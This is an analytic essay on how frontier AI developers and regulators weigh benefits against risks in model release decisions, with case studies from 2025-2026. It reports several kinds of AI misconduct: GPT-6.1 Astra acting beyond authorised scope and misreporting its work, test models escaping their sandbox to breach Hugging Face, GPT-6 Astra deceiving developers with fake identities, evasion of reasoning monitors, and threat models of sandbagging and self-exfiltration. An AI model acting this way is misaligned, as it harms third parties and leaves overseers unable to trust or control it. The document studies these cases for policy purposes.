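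### The August 2026 report and its critics

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers models up to 15 July, including Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mowshowitz, it again has a section on the benefits of Anthropic being a frontier company and again concludes that the company's AI development passes a cost-benefit test.

Anthropic's list had grown, and it included Project Glasswing, the long delay before a public release of a model like Mythos Preview, the company's refusal to allow certain uses in surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its support for state safety laws. Anthropic also listed its safeguards, its work on the character and welfare of its models, its openness about risks, its attention to job losses and its support for beneficial uses. Mowshowitz's summary includes no figures for any of these benefits.

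Several of these benefits come from restraint, such as withholding Mythos Preview from the public, so they can't help justify a general release. Safeguards reduce the harm that Anthropic's own models could do, so they belong in the estimate of remaining risk. Counting them as a benefit too would count them twice, except to the extent that other companies copy them.

The benefits and risks being compared also cover different subjects. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats. Yet Anthropic counts Glasswing, a programme for finding software flaws, among its benefits. A fair comparison would either include the harm attackers could do with the same skill or leave Glasswing out.

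Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned models had risen from very low to low, mainly because the company was less certain of its analysis. According to what Anthropic said in February, this should have made the benefits more important to its conclusion, but the conclusion did not change.

Mowshowitz thinks several of the benefits Anthropic claims are real but fall far short of what he had hoped for from the company. He objects that Anthropic can't be objective about whether its own existence is worthwhile. He can see both sides of that question himself, because much depends on how the company behaves in future. Outside reviewers have concentrated on the risks. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February conclusion about those risks rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section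 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the August section on misalignment under terms that let Anthropic veto publication.

Anthropic had enough information in August to make a rough estimate of the expected harm from novel biological weapons. Assuming damage of $100 trillion, its odds for such weapons imply expected harm of between $500 million and $200 billion a year. If Anthropic's models raised that risk by 10%, they would add between $50 million and $20 billion a year. The range is very wide, but it would have given readers an idea of how large the benefits had to be.

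Anthropic's most concrete evidence of benefits is in its Public Benefit Report, a separate document that assesses progress towards the goals in the company's charter. It describes Ebola reports and clinic dashboards, and includes a survey of 81,000 users in 159 countries, many of whom wanted AI to give them more time outside work. These benefits are closer to mundane utility than anything in the February determination. To use them in a release decision, Anthropic would have to work out which ones depended on a new model.

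Amodei writes that it is the wrong approach to ask whether AI's benefits are worth its risks as if the risks were fixed, because developers can reduce them by building AI carefully. Safeguards and training do change the risk, but some risk remains after a developer has chosen its safeguards, and Anthropic's own policy requires the company to say whether the benefits justify it.

### OpenAI's test of acceptable risk

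OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with High capability. OpenAI wants the benefits of AI to reach people, but a model's benefits don't lower the standard its safeguards must meet. The main exception to that standard is the provision on competitors, which doesn't depend on benefits to users either.

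OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has a similar rule. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI may deploy the model and records why. The record must include foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification. In the invented example, one such condition might be the discovery of a reliable way around the biology filters.

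OpenAI's framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. This defines which harms OpenAI must consider, but OpenAI doesn't specify what probability of such an incident would be acceptable. It relies instead on tiers of capability, safety margins and what it calls a "holistic judgment" of the evidence.

Benefits could still influence that judgment. Someone on the committee may be more willing to call a risk acceptable if the model is good at medicine than if it mainly writes advertisements. The framework doesn't require anyone to record that influence. Anthropic's rule at least requires the company to state its reasons, though the ones it gave in February were vague. The advantage of OpenAI's rule is that nobody can openly argue that large profits or grateful users make up for an unacceptable risk.

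### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" for abilities such as helping with biological weapons. When a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are sufficient. Before external deployment, a company governance body must find the case adequate, based on whether the safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of severe harm to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind doesn't ask for a similar case about the model's benefits.

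Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 focuses on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta stops development if a model would uniquely enable one of its catastrophic scenarios and the company can't reduce the risk. If a model gives significant uplift towards such a scenario without fully enabling it, Meta keeps the model inside the company until safeguards reduce the risk. It releases models below that level with suitable safeguards. When Meta introduced the framework, it said it would consider both benefits and risks, and it emphasised the value of open models. But the rules for the upper two levels contain no exception for a very beneficial model.

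xAI was more explicit in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It allowed that a model with a high risk of misuse in cyberattacks might be worth releasing if it helped defenders more than attackers, or if it reduced the total number of catastrophes in some other way. This is a balance, but a narrow one if the example is a guide, because both sides are in the same unit. Under that approach, the new version of the assistant could not make up for 0.001 added catastrophes a year by saving its users $3 billion worth of effort. It would have to prevent at least 0.001 catastrophes a year.

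xAI didn't say how it would show that a model met this standard. Its numerical criterion for misuse was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. That number measures how well the safeguards work, so a weak model and a very dangerous one could both pass with the same score.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale harm to health, safety and society. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

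Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to decide in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable. They must define measurable risk tiers, based largely on what a model can do, for the main dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also allow a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that may fail. They may proceed with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take further action, such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model. METR's (2025) template for company frameworks, based mainly on this chapter, has a separate heading for the decision on risk acceptance.

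The companies choose their own tiers, so the Code doesn't set a common limit on risk. It also doesn't list benefits among the grounds for accepting a risk. A company that signed the Code could presumably consider benefits when choosing its tiers, much as Koessler and colleagues recommend for risk limits. But once it found a model's risk unacceptable, it couldn't release the model on the ground that users would gain more than others would lose.

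This could create a conflict for a company that weighs benefits against risks. Anthropic might find the risk of a future model too high by its European criteria but think the benefits to the world justified it. It might then decide under its Responsible Scaling Policy to release the model, while its commitments under the Code would require it to hold the model back in Europe or reduce the risk first. So far the conflict is hypothetical, because Anthropic has rated its risks as low. The company describes its scaling policy as voluntary and deals with legal requirements in separate documents.

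### California's SB 53 and federal rules

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, choose safeguards and review both before deploying a model. With each new model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and lists the model's intended uses, but they don't have to estimate what those uses are worth.

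Under SB 53, each developer writes its own rule, and the state can fine it up to $1 million each time it breaks that rule. The law itself sets no maximum risk. Similar promises can therefore have a different legal status. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the law, so it could face a fine for deploying a model whose risk it had found unacceptable. Anthropic uses a separate compliance framework, so a poor risk-benefit determination under its voluntary policy would probably not break this law. A $1 million fine is small compared with the $3 billion a year at stake in the example.

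The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. This rule doesn't cover claims about benefits, although advertising or investor protection laws may. A company that weighs benefits against risks would therefore face a penalty under this law for understating the risks but not for exaggerating the benefits.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by prohibiting developers from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties. The governor vetoed it in 2024. American courts often judge whether a risk is reasonable by considering how likely and serious the harm is, what it would cost to prevent, and how useful the activity is. The bill might therefore have led courts to weigh a model's benefits, even though its definition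 of critical harm did not include them.

Federal officials have intervened in releases without a general standard for weighing benefits. In June 2026, the government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 using export controls, which govern who may receive a technology. Amodei mentions a White House Accord on Super Intelligence that supports placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Such evaluators and the legislation Amodei has outlined would produce better information about risk, but a regulator would still need a rule for how much risk to allow in a useful model.

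### How the rules treat a small increase

In the invented example, a new model is more useful and somewhat more dangerous but crosses no threshold. This is the case developers face most often. The table shows how each set of rules would apply to this case, and whether benefits could justify a release above the developer's limit.

| Rules | A rise that crosses no threshold | Can benefits justify exceeding the limit? |
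|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Counts towards the remaining risk in the next Risk Report | Anthropic has no fixed limit and makes a judgment |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Same tier, but OpenAI must still record why the risk is acceptable | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No new safety case unless the model reaches a critical level | No |
| Meta, 2025 | Release with suitable safeguards | No |
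| xAI, 2025 | Same target for refusing restricted requests | Yes, at xAI's discretion |
| EU Code of Practice | Full assessment, because the score has risen | No |
| SB 53 | Depends on the developer's framework | Depends on the developer's framework |

The EU Code is unusually sensitive to small increases in dangerous-capability scores. It lets companies do less testing for a "similarly safe or safer" model. One condition is that the model's scores on relevant tests are no higher than those of an earlier model that the company has already found safe, apart from a negligible margin of error. A rise from 40% to 46% would fail this condition if the test was precise enough. The company could still release the new version, but it would normally need independent outside evaluators. The Code does not require anyone to show that the improvement justifies the six-point increase.

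Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" a capable group, but since a revision in May 2026 it has covered only models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that, according to the August Risk Report, Anthropic's models may significantly help capable groups but don't meet the new threshold. The revision also broadened the range of weapons covered, from those far worse than COVID-19 in February to include those only as bad.

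Anthropic said the new wording matches the threat more closely. That may be true, since almost any good reference tool could "significantly help" an expert. But a developer that rewrites a threshold as its models approach it has an obvious conflict of interest. Mowshowitz no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects companies to change or ignore one if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model is plainly dangerous but technically below it. He would prefer them to honour a threshold even when it seems mistaken, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to make an exception.

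Under a pure threshold rule, the revision could have removed the added risk from the decision. Anthropic's balancing rule still requires the company to assess that risk and say whether the benefits justify it. This is the main advantage of version 3 for small increases, but it depends on Anthropic comparing the added risk with the added benefit. A statement that the company as a whole does more good than harm would be equally true whether Anthropic released the model with the 46% score or kept offering only the old version.

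## Release decisions in 2025 and 2026

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released several models that they thought might be dangerous, and held back several others. When a company was worried about high capability scores, it usually released the model or a close successor within a few months, with stronger safeguards. OpenAI cancelled only one launch, because the model went beyond what users had authorised and misreported what it had done. Neither company expressed the benefits and harms of these decisions in a common unit, so outsiders have to infer the reasoning from system cards, announcements and interviews.

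### Two precautionary releases in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The main benefit it claimed was in programming. Opus 4 solved 72.5% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, compared with 62.3% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. In the weapons-planning trial, Opus 4's result was close to the limit Anthropic considered acceptable. As a precaution, Anthropic added the classifiers and security measures of its third safety level.

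Some critics thought these protections were too weak. Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Soon after the launch, the safety non-profit FAR.AI reported that one of its testers had taken about six hours to get past the safeguards and obtain detailed material on a nerve agent. Separately, Apollo Research had tested an early version of Opus 4 for deception and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even inside the company. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem before the launch.

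OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and finish errands for a user. OpenAI reported that the agent scored 45.5% on a test of editing spreadsheets, compared with 20% for Microsoft's Copilot in Excel. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as "High" in biology anyway. It released the agent to paying subscribers with monitors that checked conversations for dangerous biology. Much of the early concern was instead that the agent might follow instructions hidden in a web page. Sam Altman advised against using it for anything high-stakes.

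Neither company knew whether its model had crossed the biology threshold, and both added safeguards instead of waiting to find out. The expected-value rule supports that choice when the filters interfere little with ordinary use. Few people who want help with code or spreadsheets ask about pathogens, so a biology filter doesn't affect most users, whereas a delay keeps the model from all of them. In August 2025, OpenAI also added safeguards to GPT-5 without knowing whether it had crossed the threshold.

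### An ordinary upgrade in 2026

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, is closer to the invented example. It did better than its predecessor on the virology questions and at finding software flaws, and Anthropic also reported gains in coding and office work. The company released it with biology and cyber filters, without a new uplift trial.

Opus 5.5 followed in September. With about two months between versions, even a modest delay to Opus 5 would have almost amounted to cancelling it. The 2025 laboratory trial of novices lasted eight weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis, so a developer that wanted such a trial before each upgrade would have to skip upgrades. Relying on older evidence is therefore more practical, but it means that nobody directly measures uplift for the most common kind of release.

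### Releases at OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI first released a model with its highest cyber rating, "Critical", in September 2026. In August it had said that the model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach that level, and it paused the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed the rating, and OpenAI released the model within days. Fadilpašić (2026) pointed out the contrast in the headline of *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, which adds that OpenAI "releases it anyway".

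Under OpenAI's policy, a Critical rating determines how much protection a model needs but does not by itself ban its release. The case for releasing such a model depends almost entirely on whether the protection works.

On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to paying ChatGPT users and developers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Sol costs a quarter as much as Astra per token and nearly matches it on one coding test.

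Both models also received the Critical rating for cybersecurity, so that level of ability is now available at Sol's price to anyone who can get past the safeguards. Astra was the first model OpenAI released with a High rating for AI self-improvement. In biology, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), scores fell slightly on the tests for the High level and rose slightly on those for the Critical level. He doubts that the models are Critical in biology, but isn't confident. He also worries that a model might deliberately do badly on a test it recognises.

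OpenAI added biology tests that show how closely benefit and danger can overlap. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another test, the model carries out a simulated laboratory project on three harmless organisms. A biologist would pay for these abilities, but OpenAI measures them as possible warning signs. A small rise in score on such a test could count as a benefit, a danger, or both.

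OpenAI said it had applied its "strongest safeguards yet". But it also reported that the new models were less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), and said it had adjusted the models' refusals in response. In some tests, Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks the adjustment only partly fixed the jailbreak problem, and that OpenAI has no plan for the monitor evasion. These findings matter more for a Critical model than for a weaker one because they concern the protections that justify its release.

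The same efficiency lowered the cost of both professional work and attacks, as the AI Security Institute's test on a simulated company network showed two weeks later. But GPT-6 Astra had already passed that test. Anyone who considers the November release a mistake on cyber grounds should probably object to the September release too, because it had already put a Critical model on the market.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

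On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public. In a test Anthropic had built with Mozilla, using real flaws in Firefox 147, the model had to turn a browser crash into an attack that ran the attacker's code on a user's computer. Mythos Preview fully succeeded 72.4% of the time, compared with 0.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. An eightyfold increase is too large to plausibly be noise, unlike a six-point rise on a biology test.

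Anthropic gave the model to more than 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in important software. *The Deferral Trap*, published by the University of Maryland, describes the aim as letting defenders get ahead before less responsible actors had equivalent capabilities. Most of the benefit of restricted release would therefore end once attackers had similar tools.

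Anthropic wrote in the system card that its decision to restrict the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Cyberattacks were not among the policy's core threats, and since February the policy had not included a fixed point at which Anthropic must stop. Anthropic arguably deserves credit for being more careful than its rules required. But the rules would have allowed general release even though Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for that, and the company could lift the restriction at any time.

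The restricted release was also not especially small. Partners could use the model through three large cloud providers, and Anthropic didn't block their requests when classifiers flagged them. It had good reason not to, since professional software testers ask the same questions that a cyber filter blocks. But the arrangement relied on the partners to keep control of their accounts, and contractors outside the programme later obtained access to the model for about two weeks.

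The head start ended after nine weeks, on 9 June, when Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of the successor model with cyber filters. Open-source maintainers had not yet patched most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. If the release was safe, that was due more to the filters than to the nine weeks of repairs.

### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model wrote better than earlier ones and could finish more hard tasks without human help. But it was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI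 calls the second problem "scope authorization".

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company's latest model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. The week before, the company had paused training its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation.

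Persistence is a large part of what makes an agent useful, but the two faults make it less useful as well as more dangerous. A person who can't trust an agent's account of its work has to check everything, and an agent that changes files nobody asked it to touch may take more time than it saves. OpenAI could therefore have had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra even if it had cared only about its customers.

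The decision still hurt OpenAI. It came a day before the company's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that no private company should be making such decisions. He expects some people to dismiss the announcement as a way to attract investors, and answers that investors had recently reacted badly to news about unsafe models.

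He also points to a problem with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. On the day of the announcement, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was worse than GPT-6 Astra, which stayed on the market. Comparing the two models prevented a decline but couldn't show that GPT-6 Astra was good enough.

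OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, seven weeks after the cancellation. In the invented example, a wait that long would cost users about $400 million. According to OpenAI, the new model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated office work, which suggests progress on authorisation. But it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, which resembles the dishonesty in GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI added instructions to its coding tool that substantially reduce these omissions. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra cleared the bar that the September model had missed unless OpenAI publishes that bar as a figure.

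### Capability holds and behaviour holds

In November 2026, Eadicicco reported that Anthropic had paused all general releases of its new advanced models, whereas earlier holds had each covered a single model. Amodei tied the pause to better misuse filters. He also delayed the main phase of training for the next model by at least six weeks, and said Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve capabilities. He still rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

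| Hold | Main reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Cyber capability | Restricted release at once; filtered successor public after nine weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Possible Critical cyber capability | General release in September with stronger safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unauthorised actions and dishonest reports | Launch cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra public after seven weeks |
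| Anthropic's new advanced models, November 2026 | Misuse filters not keeping up with capability | Pause still in force in early December |

A developer can end a capability hold without changing what the model can do, either by filtering dangerous requests or by giving the model only to people who have no wish to misuse it. Neither measure helps much if the model oversteps its instructions. A hospital or a bank would pass any vetting, but an overreaching agent could do the most damage in their systems. To fix this, the developer has to change the model's behaviour and then check whether the change worked.

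Both problems also arise together in security work, where an agent needs dangerous skills but must not attack anything outside its assignment. OpenAI announced a model for this work in *GPT‑6 Cyber* on 5 November. The model is trained to stay within the scope that researchers set and is offered through a trusted-access programme. If the training works, defenders can get some of the benefit that OpenAI lost by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, though in a narrower form.

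Another unreleased model, Anthropic's Model 2, fits neither kind of hold. In August Anthropic disclosed that it had built two successors to Mythos 5, which it called Model 1 and Model 2. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Model 2 was the more capable, and a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, though a smaller step than Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic's staff used it heavily to write software, generate training data and automate engineering. The disclosure doesn't show that Anthropic withheld the model because it was too dangerous, and it may have been unfinished as a product. Either way, the public had no access to a model that Anthropic was already using.

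### The Hugging Face breach

A model can cause harm even if it is held back from release. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cyber skills, and had weakened their refusals to measure their full ability. It had also deliberately left off the safeguards it uses in deployment.

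The test environment was supposed to have no open connection to the internet. By OpenAI's account, the models spent a lot of computing time looking for one. They found a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied the environment's software packages, and used it to move through OpenAI's research systems until they reached a machine with an internet connection. They then inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the test answers. They used stolen credentials and more unknown flaws to break into its servers, and took the answers from a production database. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and was already investigating it with open-source AI models when OpenAI's staff made contact.

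Not releasing the stronger model did not protect Hugging Face. In one respect the test was more dangerous than a public launch, because a launch would have kept the refusals and monitoring on. A developer needs results without safeguards to know what it is releasing, so the evaluation that informs a release decision carries its own risk. In their 2023 scheme, Shevlane and colleagues treat testing mainly as a source of information about danger, but testing a model that can find unknown flaws by itself is also dangerous.

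The incident doesn't prove that general release would have been safer, because release would have brought many more users, some of them malicious, and filters can fail. A developer may still be able to hold a model safely. OpenAI could have run the test on machines with no physical route to the internet, or used a monitor to stop the models as soon as they attacked its own systems. Those measures cost less than most release safeguards. A developer has to treat containment as a safeguard and test it, just as it tests its filters.

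Anthropic also disclosed in June that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, and that one breach involved an unreleased model. SiliconANGLE links those incidents to the higher risk rating Anthropic gave misaligned models in August. That link is compatible with the company's reduced confidence in its analysis, since such breaches are a reason to be less confident.

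### Risks of use inside the company

Testing lasts days or weeks, but staff may use an unreleased model every day for months. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with Mythos Preview, examines how such use could go wrong. A model might deliberately do poor work on safety research, hide weaknesses in code, or corrupt the data that trains its successors. It might also copy itself out of the company or keep running inside it without permission. Anthropic prioritized versions of these threats that could greatly raise the likelihood of later catastrophes, for example by half or more.

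A model causes harm through its own actions only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds. Anthropic assessed these two conditions separately. It called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released and found no sign of hidden long-term goals, yet rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model was more capable and worked with less supervision, which gave it more opportunities to do damage, including the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions Anthropic considered. A better-behaved model can therefore pose more risk if people trust it with more work.

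Anthropic also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. In about 8% of the training, for example, the program that rewarded the model had access to the model's written reasoning. A model trained this way might learn to write reasoning that looks good, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. The company didn't think these errors were significant for Mythos Preview, but said that the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models.

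By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the companies could safely release their unreleased models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The article draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees wanted to keep future models inside the companies, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

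These sources were anonymous, and alarmed people may be more likely to talk to a reporter. Still, their description matches much of what the companies have published. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

An internal-only model can still benefit the public through its results. If an unreleased model proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859, anyone could use the theorem without access to the model. This works well for a proof or a drug candidate, which people can check and publish. It works badly for everyday help, such as answering a student's questions, because the developer can't publish those answers in advance.

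Suppose the developer in the invented example holds back its new version from the public but lets its engineers use it. With filters that stop 90% of the harm, a public launch would add 0.0001 expected catastrophes a year. If the engineers' use adds 0.0005 (also an invented figure), holding the version back reduces the total only from 0.0006 to 0.0005. Users lose the whole $3 billion a year, and the added risk falls by one-sixth. If internal use adds almost nothing, holding it back avoids nearly all the added risk. The developer therefore has to estimate the risk from both internal and public use to judge whether holding it back is worthwhile.

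### Should public release come before use in AI research?

The largest danger from internal use may be that it speeds up AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is working faster by handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Taken far enough, this would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. A company that withholds its best model from customers but uses it to develop AI has slowed the spread of the benefits while doing little to slow the growth of the danger.

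In June 2026, the day after Mythos 5 launched, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard made a related complaint in a thread quoted by Willison (2026). Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself, but he argued that a company that calls for one and has the best model should prevent its own staff from using that model. Otherwise, he said, the frontier keeps moving and the company gains power over everyone else.

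Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, proposed a rule based on this kind of complaint. Amodei had proposed legislation that would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new model to develop a more capable one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) would require the model to be in public use for at least 90 days of that wait. Companies could still take time to build filters before launch, and the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research.

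His central argument is that building a successor is by far the most dangerous use of a model. If a company doesn't trust its monitors to catch a model helping someone make a weapon, it can't trust them to catch a group of agents corrupting the next model's training. He therefore thinks a company must solve all the problems of public release anyway before it lets a model build its successor.

That argument is persuasive when a company withholds a model because of its behaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra acted without permission and misreported its actions, the faults that would matter most in an agent with access to a training system. If it was too unreliable for customers, OpenAI had little reason to trust it with research.

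The argument is weaker when a company withholds a model because of its dangerous capabilities. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because outsiders might use it to attack software, which its own engineers presumably had no wish to do. A filter that a determined criminal can defeat may be inadequate for public release but irrelevant to an engineer who isn't trying to defeat it. Public release and internal use both raise problems with monitoring and the model's own behaviour, but public release also brings malicious users, whom a company can mostly exclude from internal use.

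Patel also makes an argument about incentives that doesn't depend on the subset claim. He expects the gap between internal and public models to grow, because a launch requires filters, user interfaces, legal work and training in skills that AI research doesn't need, such as making slides. He argues that as progress speeds up, the time spent on this work sets a company further back in the race, and revenue from current customers matters less than reaching superintelligence first. He cites an estimate in a leaked investor letter that about a third of all Claude use is now Anthropic's own, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. Under his rule, a company that wanted to use a model for research would have to make it safe for the public, and governments would see what the model could do.

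Public use would also produce evidence of a kind Anthropic already relies on. Its April assessment counted the lack of warning signs from earlier models in wide use as a reason to think that its training methods don't produce models with dangerous hidden goals. But Anthropic also recognised that a misaligned model could do nothing noticeable for many months, even after public deployment. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, finds Patel's essay very convincing overall but also doubts how much a quiet public period would prove. Ninety days without trouble would be good evidence about common faults, such as lying about finished work, but poor evidence about rare or deliberate sabotage.

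The rule could also backfire, because a company that badly wants to use a model for research would have a strong reason to decide that its filters are ready for the public. In September, OpenAI was able to cancel a launch and keep working on the same base model. Under Patel's rule, cancelling would also have stopped any use of GPT-6.1 Astra to develop its successor, which would have given OpenAI more reason to go ahead with the launch. The rule would reduce total risk only if someone other than the company checked that the public version was safe enough.

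### What later misuse shows about earlier decisions

Within six months of launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported two serious cases of misuse of Claude Code, its programming tool. In one, a criminal used it to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment. In the other, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used it to attack about 30 targets and broke into a few of them, with AI doing an estimated 80% to 90% of the work.

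These cases show that people could defeat or deceive the safeguards and that the danger was real. They reveal little about Anthropic's May 2025 precaution, because it concerned biological weapons and the misuse was in cybersecurity, where the company had no formal threshold. The fairest criticism is that Anthropic had prepared more carefully for biological weapons than for cyber misuse.

Judging whether the releases did more harm than good would require knowing what the attackers would have done with other tools, and weighing the added damage against what programmers and their customers gained. The attackers' choice of Claude Code is some evidence that it suited their purpose better than the alternatives, so the marginal risk was probably above zero, but their choice doesn't show by how much. A good release decision can still turn out badly, so a developer's record should include what it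 knew at the time.

The number of reported cases is a poor guide as well. A company that looks harder for misuse will find more of it, and one that publishes its model's weights may find almost none, because it can't see what people do with them. Ranking developers by disclosed incidents would penalize those that monitor and report.

The absence of incidents is even harder to interpret for biology. No known biological catastrophe has followed the release of Opus 4, but at an expected rate of 0.01 catastrophes a year, the chance of 18 months without one was 98.5%, and at twice that rate it was still 97%. The record therefore doesn't show whether the biology filters were necessary or excessive.

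The same difficulty applies when a company holds a model back. Nobody can count the attacks that didn't happen because Mythos Preview stayed with selected defenders, or the flaws that others would have repaired with access to it. Developers could learn more from events that are common enough to count, such as successful jailbreaks, harmless requests that were blocked, unauthorised actions by agents, and flaws patched before anyone exploited them. If a developer predicted these numbers before a launch and published the actual numbers afterwards, outsiders could at least check whether its judgment was improving.

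## Who should judge, and what a release framework must specify

If a developer published its predictions and the outcomes, outsiders could check its judgment after each launch, but the developer would still decide whether to release. Many people distrust that arrangement because the developer earns the revenue from a release, chooses most of the tests and holds most of the evidence.

### The developer's conflict of interest

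Financial incentives alone can lead a developer to choose a release that does more harm than good, even if it calculates honestly, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose the developer in the invented example is worth $500 billion and would earn an extra $600 million a year from the new version. It releases the model without filters, the uplift is 1.1, and a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. Its shareholders run a 0.001 chance each year of losing everything, an expected loss of $500 million, which leaves them $100 million ahead. For the world as a whole, the expected damage is $10 billion a year, while users gain $3 billion.

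William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years before resigning, thinks people who have spent years building something and making it safe can't be trusted to think critically about how it might go wrong. He recalls that the first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework didn't specify whether the company would release a model at its "Critical" level. A senior executive asked him, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. OpenAI then promised not to release High or Critical systems unless it could reduce the risk. Saunders remained uneasy because the chief executive would still decide whether a model was safe enough and could overrule the advisory group.

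A developer also decides what counts as a worrying result. It chooses the tasks, how much effort testers put in, and the score at which it must act, and it can change any of these as a model approaches that score.

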